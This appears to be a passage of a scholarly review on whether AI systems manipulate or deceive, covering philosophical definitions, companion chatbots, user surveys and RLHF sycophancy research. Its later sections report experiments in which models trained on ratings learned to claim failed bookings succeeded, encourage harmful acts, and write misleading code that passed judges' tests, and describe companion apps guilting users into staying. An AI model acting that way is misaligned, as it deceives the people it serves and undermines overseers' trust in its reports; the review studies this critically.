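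The condition resembles the function account of deceit, since both depend on why a behaviour exists or persists. But the influence doesn't have to mislead anyone, so the condition can apply to guilt and changes of taste as well as to false beliefs. Both also have trouble with by-products. A recommender may show a quarrel video because it holds the viewer's attention today. If the video also makes the viewer like quarrels more, but that effect is not part of why the system showed it, then on a strict reading the system has manipulated the viewer's attention and not their taste. We can't tell whether the system manipulated the viewer's taste just from seeing that it changed.

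Some people will feel that this repair changes the subject, and that manipulation without a manipulator's intention is really something else. Pepp and her co-authors distinguish three routes that a theory of machine manipulation could take:

- *Analyse the current concept.* The theory would describe what people already mean by manipulation. If it turned out that they mean something intentional, then Instagram's algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone.
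- *Extend the word.* We could decide to use "manipulation" for machines too, because what they do is similar enough, much as people came to speak of a computer's memory.
- *Improve the concept for its purposes.* We could ask what the concept is for, such as warning people or protecting their ability to make their own decisions, and then revise it so that it does this better.

Disputes about AI manipulation can easily become confused when some people are analyzing the current concept and others are proposing to improve it. The objection that "manipulate" has always implied a manipulator is a good one against an analysis, but a weak one against a proposal to change the concept.

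Klenk thinks the choice of definition has practical results for engineers trying to build a system that doesn't manipulate. If they define manipulation as hidden influence, they will add disclosures, but if they define it as indifference to reasons, they will have to change what the system optimises for. He leaves open how far practical considerations should outweigh accuracy about the ordinary concept. The third route seems to us the most sensible for regulating machines, provided that people who take it admit that they are proposing to change the concept. A concept revised to protect people may be a poor guide to blame, for instance, because it could apply even when nobody did anything deliberately.

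### Four axes and a recommender

Carroll and colleagues are interested in AI systems that manipulate people although their designers didn't intend it. They sort existing definitions by four properties, or axes, on which the definitions rely to different degrees:

1. *Incentives*: whether changing a person would raise the system's reward, or lower its loss, in training.
2. *Intent*: whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
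3. *Covertness*: how far the person is unaware of the attempt to change them.
4. *Harm*: whether the change leaves the person worse off.

They define a system as manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The system doesn't need a mind or moral status to meet this definition, and its designers remain responsible for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender picks one video a day for a viewer who likes cooking. At first, the viewer watches a cooking video for 10 minutes and a quarrel video for only 4. After three quarrel videos, the viewer acquires a taste for them and watches each later one for 20 minutes. The total viewing time depends on how far ahead the system plans.

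| Days the system plans for | Minutes watched if it always picks cooking | Minutes watched if it always picks quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 |
| 10 | 100 | 152 |

A system that optimizes for four days or fewer does best by showing cooking videos. One that optimizes for five days or more does better by changing the viewer's taste first. Carroll and colleagues describe this with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows the system's decisions, the things they affect, and the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions through that thing to its reward. Here the path runs from today's video to the viewer's later taste, and then to later viewing time.

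A system won't necessarily act on an incentive. It may have too little data to learn that tastes change, or its training may have produced a less effective policy. A bad outcome doesn't prove there was an incentive either, since an untrained system could, by a very unlikely coincidence, do everything a skilled manipulator would. This is why the list includes intent. Systems often try actions at random to learn their effects, and one that happened to show quarrels for a week would have changed the viewer's taste by accident, even if the change also helped it meet its objective.

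To tell planning from accident, we could change the facts and see whether the system adapts. Suppose quarrel videos stopped affecting anyone's taste. A system that had picked them to change the viewer would go back to cooking videos, because quarrel videos would never get more than 4 minutes a day. If it kept picking quarrel videos, it was probably doing so for some other reason. Ward and colleagues applied a similar test for intention to GPT-4. The test may be easier here, since an experimenter with a simulated viewer can change one fact without changing any words.

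It is less clear whether the influence is covert. The viewer probably knows that the system picks videos to hold people's attention, but not that it is influencing their taste. People can be ignorant of a system's decision procedure, its training, or even its existence, and Carroll and colleagues don't think there is a general answer about which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people doesn't settle whether the influence is covert, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

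Harm is the hardest axis to measure. One could compare the viewer's new taste with the taste they would have had without the recommender, but "without" could mean random videos, the newest videos, a competitor's recommender, or no platform. Then somebody has to judge whether the difference is bad. Leaving harm out would avoid these problems, but calling all intentional influence manipulative would make a tutoring program manipulative for putting maths exercises in the best order for learning. Such a program would be useless if it didn't try to change what students believe. Students can also ask for that kind of influence, which makes it very different from the recommender's.

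A designer can remove the incentive in the example without settling what counts as harm. If the system chooses videos on the false assumption that tastes never change, it will predict 4 minutes a day from quarrels and 10 from cooking, and will pick cooking. Carroll and colleagues call this hiding the incentive. It may not be enough, because engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust recommenders. If they keep the versions that make the most money, they may end up selecting for long-term changes in users even though no version plans beyond today.

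Incentives are also harder to find in language models. A companion chatbot might use guilt because guilt kept users talking and its training rewarded that. Or it might have learned from novels that lovers often use guilt when someone leaves. In that case, examiners would learn nothing about manipulation from the score that training improved, because the problem is in the training data. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole training process.

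### Does all manipulation deceive?

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, arguing that people can manipulate each other without causing false beliefs. This view is common, but philosophers have defended almost every possible relationship between the two.

Radim Bělohrad argues that all manipulation is deceptive. As Cohen reconstructs it, the argument has two premises:

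1. All manipulators conceal their true intentions.
2. Concealing one's intentions gives the other person a false belief about one's state of mind, which is deception.

Cohen rejects both. Against the first, he gives examples of manipulation that the victim sees through. In one, a mother objects to a trivial choice her daughter has made by bringing up everything she suffered to raise her. The daughter knows exactly what her mother is doing but gives in anyway. In another, from Barnhill, two parents are discussing whether to go camping when one calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The other parent sees what is happening but can't bear to disappoint the children.

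Bělohrad replies that a manipulator can never be fully explicit about the plan, and that if the victim sees through it and still can't resist, it is coercion. Carroll and colleagues also class influence as coercion if people are aware of it and don't agree to it. But this stretches coercion a long way. Doctors know why drug companies send them charming sales representatives, and they still prescribe more of the drugs, but it would be odd to say that the companies forced them. A plan can also work when it is explicit, since placebos have helped patients whose doctors told them openly what the pills were.

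The companion app's farewell is another case of open influence. A user who reads "You're leaving already?" can see that somebody built the app to urge them to stay, and can close it at any time, but may still stay out of guilt. If this isn't coercion, and the user has no false belief about the app's purpose, then Bělohrad's account doesn't cover it.

Cohen tries to refute the second premise with the example of Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since his stroke. She is about to buy a shelf when she remembers that he was proud of his carpentry, so she tells him truthfully that she needs one, and he insists on making it. Isaac thinks she came to get help, but her real purpose was to help him. Cohen says that she manipulated him but didn't deceive him, since neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives. This example is less convincing than the open ones, because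 Nicole meant Isaac to have a false belief about why she came, and the traditional definition counts that as deception even when the motive is kind.

### Is all deceit manipulation?

Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville take the opposite view to Bělohrad's. In a passage that Cohen quotes, they hold that "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception" and that manipulation which isn't covert is only manipulation. On their view, the mother is manipulative but not deceptive, whereas a liar is both. Noggle's ideals lead to a similar conclusion, because one of them is that beliefs should be true, and anyone who gives someone a false belief makes them fall short of it.

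If covert manipulation is always deception, many of the test cases count as deceit after all. A navigation app that secretly steers drivers past a billboard would deceive them even if none of them came to believe anything false about the route. This is a large extension of the concept, and it is more natural to say that the app hid something from the drivers. If the extension were accepted, accounts that make hiddenness central to manipulation would also have no cases of manipulation without deceit.

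Cohen thinks deception and manipulation only partly overlap. He argues that some manipulation isn't deceptive, then gives three reasons to think that some deception isn't manipulative.

The function and effects accounts of deceit both allow unintentional deception, whereas manipulation has to be at least partly intentional. Krstić's later, functional view counts fireflies as deceptive, but it would be strange to say that a firefly manipulates in Baron's sense. So anyone who requires intention for manipulation but not for deceit can't treat manipulation as the wider category. Pepp and her co-authors' condition would let manipulation be the wider category again, since a firefly's flash occurs partly because of how males respond to it.

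Cohen's second reason is the example of Larry, who makes up stories for pleasure and doesn't care how they affect anyone. Cohen says that Larry deceives people without manipulating them, since he isn't trying to influence them. But on the traditional definition Larry doesn't deceive them either, because he doesn't intend them to believe him. The example works only for people who already think that telling a believable falsehood to an unsuspecting listener is enough to count as deception.

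Cohen's third example is better. Smith is in a foul mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. He knows it does, but he fears another question, so he snaps "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. Smith has lied, and he meant the passer-by to believe him. But manipulators typically study their victims and work on them as if pulling levers, and Smith has given the passer-by no thought. Cohen admits this isn't a proof, because nobody has a complete theory of manipulation to test it against. Someone who accepts Noggle's ideals can still insist that the lie was manipulative, just very crude.

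The example also suggests that misleading people with true statements may be more manipulative than lying to them. Someone who misleads with the truth has to predict what the listener will infer from it, whereas a liar can just state the falsehood. The language model in Selective truth relies on such predictions when it picks different facts for each of a million readers. If Cohen is right, using only true sentences doesn't make its messages more innocent, and may make them worse.

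### Where the boundary falls, and whether it matters morally

In an earlier paper, Cohen distinguished deception, which gives a person's judgement false information to work with, from manipulation, which interferes with how the judgement works. A drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue, knowing that people associate blue with calm, may lead customers to think that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The traditional definition would call this deception, because the company has intentionally caused a false belief. Cohen disagrees, because pills have to be some colour and a colour isn't a claim.

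He says the same of a shop that advertises a discount for cash when its neighbour advertises an equal surcharge for cards. Most people will think the first shop is cheaper, but both signs are accurate. He still counts a true statement with a false implication, like Mary's remark about Valentino, as deception, because competent listeners would take the falsehood to be part of the message.

Cohen thinks the boundary matters because deception is usually worse than other manipulation. People have a duty not to tell each other falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure others reason well about what they hear. Don Fallis replies in *Deceiving versus manipulating* that cases like the blue pills are even more common online than Cohen suggests. If Cohen were right that such cases are usually less bad, much of what happens on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception,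 which is hard to believe. Fallis prefers to define deception in terms of evidence, and doesn't think it is worse than other manipulation. A single message can also combine the two mechanisms, for example by frightening readers, which disturbs their judgement, and then giving them a misleading statistic.

Cohen's argument that manipulation is often innocent depends heavily on facts about people. We smile to put others at ease, wait for a good moment to ask a favour, and keep many of our thoughts private. A person who did none of this would be unbearable, and a duty to reveal every motive would destroy privacy and dignity. These are good reasons to tolerate mild manipulation between neighbours. They are much weaker reasons to tolerate a company's chatbot making people feel guilty for going to bed, since the company could stop this without exposing anyone's private thoughts. A chatbot may still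 need some tact, such as not bringing up its optimisation targets when it first responds to a grieving user.

### One test or two

The relationship between manipulation and deceit affects how people test AI systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their ability to reason. It treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case. On this view, a good enough test for manipulation should also detect deceit. If Bělohrad were right, a good enough test for deceit would instead detect all manipulation.

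If deceit and manipulation only overlap, developers need to test for both. A check for false claims would miss the companion's use of guilt. A check for pressure on people's reasoning might miss a customer-service chatbot that says no staff are available just to end the conversation. Like Smith on the street corner, the chatbot can lie successfully without knowing anything about the person it deceives.

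The word "deliberately" in these definitions also raises the problem of machine minds again. A chatbot whose flattery survived training because it pleased raters may not do anything deliberately. Moving from deceit to manipulation lets us describe harms that don't involve false beliefs, but we would still need to find an intention unless we also accepted something like Klenk's functional version or Pepp and her co-authors' condition. We would then have to investigate why the system behaves as it does.

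The definitions also point to different remedies. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling people about it should end it. The labels that Smith, Eslami and colleagues showed their participants did greatly weaken a chatbot's harmful steering. But someone who knows what the app is doing and still stays in a conversation out of guilt would learn nothing new from a label, so the remedy is for the app to stop making them feel guilty.

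## Systems that mislead by what they appear to be

A companion app can make people feel guilty about leaving only if they feel they are leaving someone. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) attribute this impression to four features of such systems: they talk about their own states in the first person, name and mirror the user's emotions, remember earlier conversations, and present what they do as help or care. None of these is deceptive on its own, but together they invite people to treat the exchange as a human relationship. Some writers conclude that the main deceit in AI lies in how systems look, sound and behave, and that checking their statements one by one will miss it.

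### Illusions that users help to create

In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a program whose synthetic voice hesitated as it booked an appointment with a hair salon. The employee who answered apparently thought she was talking to a person, which is an ordinary false belief. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale (2021) is more interested in people who know they are talking to a machine and still respond to it socially, for example by wishing Amazon's Alexa good night. Natale calls what makes them do so *banal deception*.

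Banal deception is ordinary, and it has some value for users, since a voice assistant is easier to live with if they can talk to it as they would to a person. Users take it for granted and don't think of it as deception. It also leaves a lot to the imagination, because a voice without a face lets each user picture someone different. Designers plan it, using what they know about human psychology, so Natale calls it "deception" rather than "illusion", since "illusion" doesn't imply that anyone brought the effect about.

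People can knowingly take part in a deception that they don't notice. For example, an iPhone owner can know that Siri is a program, and enjoy joking with it, without ever asking why Apple gave it a humanlike voice or how the voice affects them.

Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, applies the idea to newer systems. ChatGPT shows its answers word by word, as if someone were typing, which may encourage people to think of it as a person. This example is weaker than it looks because language models produce text one piece at a time, so showing each piece as it arrives also saves users from waiting. An artificial pause that made a chatbot seem to be thinking would be a better example.

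Natale also counts cinema as banal deception, because a film makes a series of still pictures look like movement. One could object that the concept then covers nearly all perception. Natale answers that deception comes in degrees, and that we won't understand fraud until we understand the milder forms it builds on. That is a good reason to study the milder forms, but not to call them deception. People in a cinema have paid for the illusion and don't believe anything false about what is in front of them.

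The idea is more useful as a warning about what designers can do with an illusion once they have created it. Natale points out that a companion chatbot designed to evoke empathy seems harmless until the company uses its customers' affection to influence their politics.

### Three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, draws finer distinctions. On this account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, and this serves some further end, either the robot's own or someone else's. The signal can be a statement, a facial expression or a movement. Danaher sorts the cases by what the signal is about:

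- *External state deception* is about the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might make patients think they are ill, to tempt them into treatment they don't need.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks. A robot might cry or express concern although it feels nothing.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording.

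Danaher thinks that external state deception raises no special problem, because whatever rules apply to people who mislead others about the world should apply to robots too. (Tarsney, who wants stricter standards for AI, would disagree.)

The argument is mostly about superficial states. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", and that robots that show emotion trick people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Danaher replies with *ethical behaviourism*, the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another being feels, at least for deciding how to treat it. People know their own feelings directly but have to judge a partner's feelings by what the partner says and does.

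Danaher then argues that no other evidence should override behaviour. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue, yet they behave much like anyone else, and nobody thinks their affection is fake. If one of them turned out to have no brain at all, it would be hard to say why their affection should stop counting. So if a robot consistently behaves like a friend, people have good enough reason to treat it as one, and its signs of affection aren't deceptive merely because they come from a robot.

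This argument is less convincing for chatbots than for the robots Danaher had in mind. Behaviour is good evidence of a feeling when the feeling is the best explanation of the behaviour. A language model is trained on human writing, in which people who have been apart often say "I missed you", so it will produce the phrase in the right places whether or not it misses anyone. Its words are therefore much weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person, though this doesn't prove that it feels nothing.

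Danaher's ethical behaviourism requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, so painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. A robot that is sometimes affectionate and sometimes works against its user's interests may be a "false friend". By that standard, a companion app that tells users it exists solely for them, then uses guilt to keep them from logging off, sends a deceptive signal even if nobody finds out whether it has feelings.

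### What critics of robot companions object to

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots can't meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is unethical to replace real company with an imitation. Their objection has force even if the imitation is perfect. Suppose a woman learns after thirty happy years that her husband never loved her. She will probably feel that her marriage lacked something all along, although she had every reason to believe in it at the time.

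Ethical behaviourism doesn't answer this, because it is a view about evidence. Danaher says that it leaves open what feelings are and whether a robot has them. The wife's belief was reasonable but false. Most people very much want somebody to care about them, and a robot's owner could be in the same position as the wife and lack this.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, writing in 2010 about robots in elder care, also worried about deception and about treating old people like children. They accepted that robots could improve older people's lives if introduced carefully, but feared, as the Sparrows did, that robots would reduce older people's human contact. This loss of contact may be the more serious problem, and it doesn't depend on deception. A care home resident who understands exactly what a robot is will still be lonelier if the home buys the robot and then cuts staff.

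### Hidden states and betrayal

Danaher considers hidden state deception much worse than the superficial kind, and uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's account of betrayal to explain why. Margalit distinguishes *thin* relations, such as a sale, which involve limited duties, from *thick* relations, such as friendship, which rest on shared memories and a sense of belonging and require loyalty. On his account, betraying someone means giving them good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, usually because of dealings with a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

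Companies market some robots as friends or carers, and a robot that spends years with someone can build a shared history with them. If it secretly gathers information for its manufacturer, it betrays that person, which Danaher thinks is worse than similar spying by other technology. The manufacturer can't excuse this as loyalty to the company, because the robot's close relationship is with the user.

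Danaher adds that people who think all friendship with robots is fake can't easily explain what is so bad about this, but it seems they can. If a swindler pretends to love someone in order to rob them, the relationship was never real, but the victim still has good reason to feel betrayed, because the swindler invited their trust and then exploited it. A critic such as Turkle can say that the company did the same with an imitation of friendship. This also puts the blame on the company, which can be held to account.

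A chatbot is more likely to have a hidden aim than a hidden camera. Danaher suggests always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, the character who writes another man's love letters, so that Roxane falls in love with someone who doesn't exist.

### Four types of deception in generative AI

The philosopher Judith Simon sorts cases of deception involving chatbots and image generators by what people get wrong in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2025).

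| What people are wrong about | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether they are dealing with a person | A client thinks a chatbot is a human psychotherapist |
| What the AI is capable of | A user thinks a chatbot feels empathy |
| Content made with AI | A reader trusts a fake scientific paper with invented references |
| What the AI tool does | Someone treats a chatbot as a search engine, although it writes new text instead of retrieving existing text |

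Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves address the first type but do little about the second, which can affect people who already know they are using a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s, when users credited his simple program ELIZA with empathy even though they knew what it was. The second type is what Danaher calls superficial state deception, so the two philosophers disagree about whether the most common complaint against companion chatbots is about deception. The fourth type has become less clear-cut because many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, though they still write the summary themselves.

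Simon argues that deception doesn't require intent, and compares it with discrimination. A hiring rule can disadvantage one group without anyone meaning it to, and it is easier to hold an employer responsible if nobody has to prove a motive. Simon wants the same for AI developers, but admits that this blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. The comparison supports holding developers responsible for harm they didn't intend, but it also suggests a limit to that responsibility. American employers can defend a rule with unequal effects by showing that the job requires it, and a developer might similarly argue that a warm, humanlike voice makes an assistant easier to use.

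### What ChatGPT users report

Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. Given a list of possible faults, 54% of respondents said they had seen oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual errors and 16% fabricated stories. Half had encountered such answers while doing research.

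Afterwards, 54% kept using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. About half blamed its designers, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. In the interviews, partly right answers troubled people most. One person had asked for leading figures in marketing and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Another admitted accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects as true.

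These figures don't show how common such answers are, because the researchers recruited only people who said they had already received deceptive ones. The interviews date from early 2024, and complaints about outdated information may be less frequent now that chatbots can search the web. The survey also covers only part of what Natale means by banal deception, because the researchers asked about faulty answers but not about appearances, such as voices, names or displays of feeling.

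The interviews do offer some evidence of what people ordinarily mean by deceit. Although the 12 participants were chosen because they had met "deceptive" answers, most were reluctant to accuse ChatGPT of deceiving them. Nine said that it doesn't deceive on purpose, because it isn't conscious. One of the nine said, "I take it as incompetence."

### What the user of a caring companion believes

The user in the Caring companion case knows that the chatbot is software but still feels loved. It isn't obvious that this person believes anything false. Danaher describes a proposal by Damiano and Dumouchel that emotional cues set off immediate reactions that don't depend on beliefs. If so, the user can feel loved without believing that the chatbot loves them, just as someone can cry at a film without believing that its events are real.

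Another possibility is that the user does believe, in some sense, that someone is there. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) discusses evidence that people's behaviour toward a machine can suggest they see a mind in it even when they deny this. To test whether such beliefs matter, Banks and Li had members of the public read a description of Jackie, a companion on the app Replika, and then chat with it for 15 minutes. One version described Jackie as a program with no mind or emotion, and the other as a companion with a "deep mind and emotion." If people respond to companions purely out of social habit, the description should make no difference.

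The description made a small difference. Most participants were sceptical, and on average they rated Jackie's capacity to feel at 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read that Jackie had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it, but no more inclined to think that it could inspire or improve them. This suggests that belief plays some part in the sense of companionship. However, the second description also made Jackie sound warmer and more thoughtful, which might explain the result instead. Participants also spent only 15 minutes with Jackie, which is a poor guide to how a lonely person would feel after a year.

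*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 more experienced users, who spent over three hours a week on either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 of them. Among the Replika users, 28% thought that some AI is already sentient, meaning it can have good and bad experiences, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. People who already believe this may be more likely to choose Replika, so the app didn't necessarily persuade them. We also can't be certain that they are wrong, since scientists disagree about machine consciousness. But a company that tells customers its product has feelings is claiming to know something nobody has established.

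In the interviews, many Replika users were deeply attached to their chatbots but hesitated to call them persons, a combination the researchers call *bounded personhood*. One woman was heartbroken when her Replika said it wanted a week or two of vacation from her. She begged its forgiveness as if it were a partner, but then treated it as software by erasing the conversation from its memory. It is hard to say which action shows what she really believed, and there may be no single answer. Natale argues that people can believe in media and not believe in them at the same time.

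Someone who is quite sure that a chatbot has no feelings can still believe that it is on their side. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) quotes Replika's website, which calls the product "The AI companion who cares" and promises that it is "Always on your side". A user can dismiss the first claim as advertising but rely on the second. One of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed, a woman whose disability keeps her largely at home, valued her Replika because "It's probably not going to reject me", and another user thought that Replikas were honest.

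Those beliefs can be false regardless of what happens inside the software. A company can withdraw a model that people have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025 before temporarily restoring it in response to complaints. It can also design a companion to prolong conversations that the user wants to end. If the Caring companion case involves deceit, it seems most likely to be here, and it is closer to Danaher's hidden states than to the superficial states that most critics object to.

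Some users take chatbots' displays of feeling literally. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who developed delusions while using chatbots. All of them misjudged whether the chatbot was sentient, and in all but one person's logs the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. These users are far from typical, but the pattern suggests that chatbots make such claims most often when users are most inclined to believe them. In these conversations, the problem is what the chatbot says as well as how it seems.

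### How companions change what people do

Most of what we know about lasting changes in behaviour comes from users' own accounts. One divorced man told Manoli and colleagues that he stopped looking for human partners as soon as he met his Replika, which gave him all he needed "without the hassle". Another user took his Replika for walks in the park on his phone, though he said it wasn't the same as holding hands with someone. Many others said their chatbots added to their human relationships rather than replacing them. Replika users also reported more depression than ChatGPT users, but we can't tell from a single survey whether the app made them depressed or depressed people turned to the app. Banks and Li cite some studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and others in which they made it worse.

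None of these changes clearly requires a false belief. The man who gave up dating may have fully understood what his Replika was and preferred it. Xu and colleagues argue, for a similar reason, that making chatbots sound less human may not prevent harm. A chatbot that answers bad news with a plain list of options could displace a person's friends as easily as one that offers sympathy, if both are available at any hour. Removing the warmth would also deprive isolated people of something that helps them.

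## Does it matter whether the system aims to mislead?

Most of the ChatGPT users Zhan, Xu and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to call false answers deceit, because they thought the chatbot wasn't giving them on purpose. Defenders of the intention account agree, and object that a definition that ignores a system's aims will count honest mistakes as deception and so fail the error condition.

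### Mary's phone and the seahorse emoji

Thormann begins with a human example. One Monday, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he mocks her for getting the day wrong. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, which convinces him that it is Tuesday. When they find the seminar room empty, she can fairly tell him that she made a mistake and didn't deceive him.

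Applied to people, Tarsney's definition instead counts Mary's statement as deceptive, because it moves John away from what he would believe if he had all the relevant information, including the date. Under Dung's minimal definition, someone deceives if they cause a false belief because that belief serves their goals. Mary wants John to stop mocking her, and his false belief achieves that, so she seems to meet this definition too.

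The same happens with the chatbot that wrongly confirms that a seahorse emoji exists and links to a forum post. Under Tarsney's definition, that answer is deceptive. To apply Dung's definition, Thormann supposes that the chatbot has the goal of getting good ratings, and that citing sources helps because it convinces people. The user's false belief then serves the chatbot's goal. But the chatbot represents the emoji as real, so it seems to be no more of a deceiver than Mary.

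Some invented answers could meet Dung's definition in a similar way. If made-up details lead users to think a chatbot is competent, and their ratings then make it more likely to invent details, their false belief helps to explain why it does so.

Thormann takes the error condition to require only that *most* typical errors fall outside deception, so a definition can get some strange cases wrong. This standard is reasonable, but the emoji case is hard to dismiss as strange, since repeating a source's mistake is one of the most common ways to be wrong.

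### Replies to the objection

Thormann himself points out that neither definition was meant to cover deception as a whole. Tarsney defines a deceptive statement, and Dung defines the minimum capability for deception. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more than whether a falsehood serves the system's goals. The cases therefore show that neither definition can simply replace the ordinary concept.

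Tarsney can also accept the verdict on the emoji. His definition is meant to support rules that protect people who read AI-generated text, and a patient who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot needs a correction whether or not the chatbot was sincere. But people usually use "deceptive" as an accusation. A regulator who fined companies for statements that are deceptive in Tarsney's sense would fine them for every convincing mistake, including those no reasonable developer could have prevented. The definition is therefore much better for deciding where notes and corrections are needed than for deciding what to punish.

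Defenders of the function account can instead read "because" more strictly. Mary would have shown John the phone even if it had been Tuesday. People keep the habit of producing evidence because evidence usually settles arguments correctly, and the falsity of John's belief plays no part in explaining that habit. Likewise, training may reward citations because sources are usually right. A chatbot that denied the emoji existed and linked to the Unicode list would presumably have scored at least as well. On this reading, misleading isn't the function of either Mary's behaviour or the chatbot's, and we can tell this without knowing what the chatbot believes.

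This seems to be the best answer to the error condition, but it depends on whether a true answer would have scored just as well in training.

### How approval can reward a falsehood

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Asking people about every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict the judgements and use its scores instead.

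*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Its idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then scales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a user says something false, and the base model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time (these numbers are invented). Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. At β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and correction keeps its weight of 0.70, so the trained model agrees 0.82 ÷ 1.52, or 54%, of the time.

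| How often the base model agrees | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

If both answers earned the same reward, nothing would change. The bottom row shows that training has much less effect when the base model almost always corrects the user. The model doesn't have to want anything for this to happen, as long as agreeing with a false belief tends to earn more reward than correcting it. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose closing the gap by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

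Here the true answer scores lower than the flattering one, which is the kind of evidence the emoji case lacks. But this doesn't settle whether raters believe the flattery or merely enjoy it, and we need to know which to apply the function account.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proves that sycophancy can arise even without users liking flattery, if they check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A falsehood that fits what the user already thinks is then less likely to be caught. If that is why a chatbot agrees with people, its agreement persists because they believe it, and it should count as deceptive on the function account.

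Training on user approval has also caused trouble in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which made the model extremely sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI withdrew the update and partly blamed the weight it had given to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

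### Experiments on training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour in simulations. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users wanted help with a booking, asked about politics, talked through personal problems as if in therapy, or were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

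In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when the user wanted encouragement. The chatbot had started with safety training and behaved well in nearly all conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

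When the researchers had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. Training often left the models' scores on standard sycophancy tests unchanged. These results show what a model can learn from ratings of this kind, but not how common such ratings are, because no real users took part.

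*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did use real people. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

After approval training, people accepted 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model in that task had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model had learned to write incorrect code that passed the judges' tests and was harder to read.

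Researchers often cite this as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but the experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that the code cut the stories to 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although most were thousands of tokens long. The model usually couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left, and the reward model didn't see the story at all.

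Chandna and colleagues ran the training again with full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the newer model or the reasoning must also have helped. They tested only one of the setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a judge who has no time to read it.

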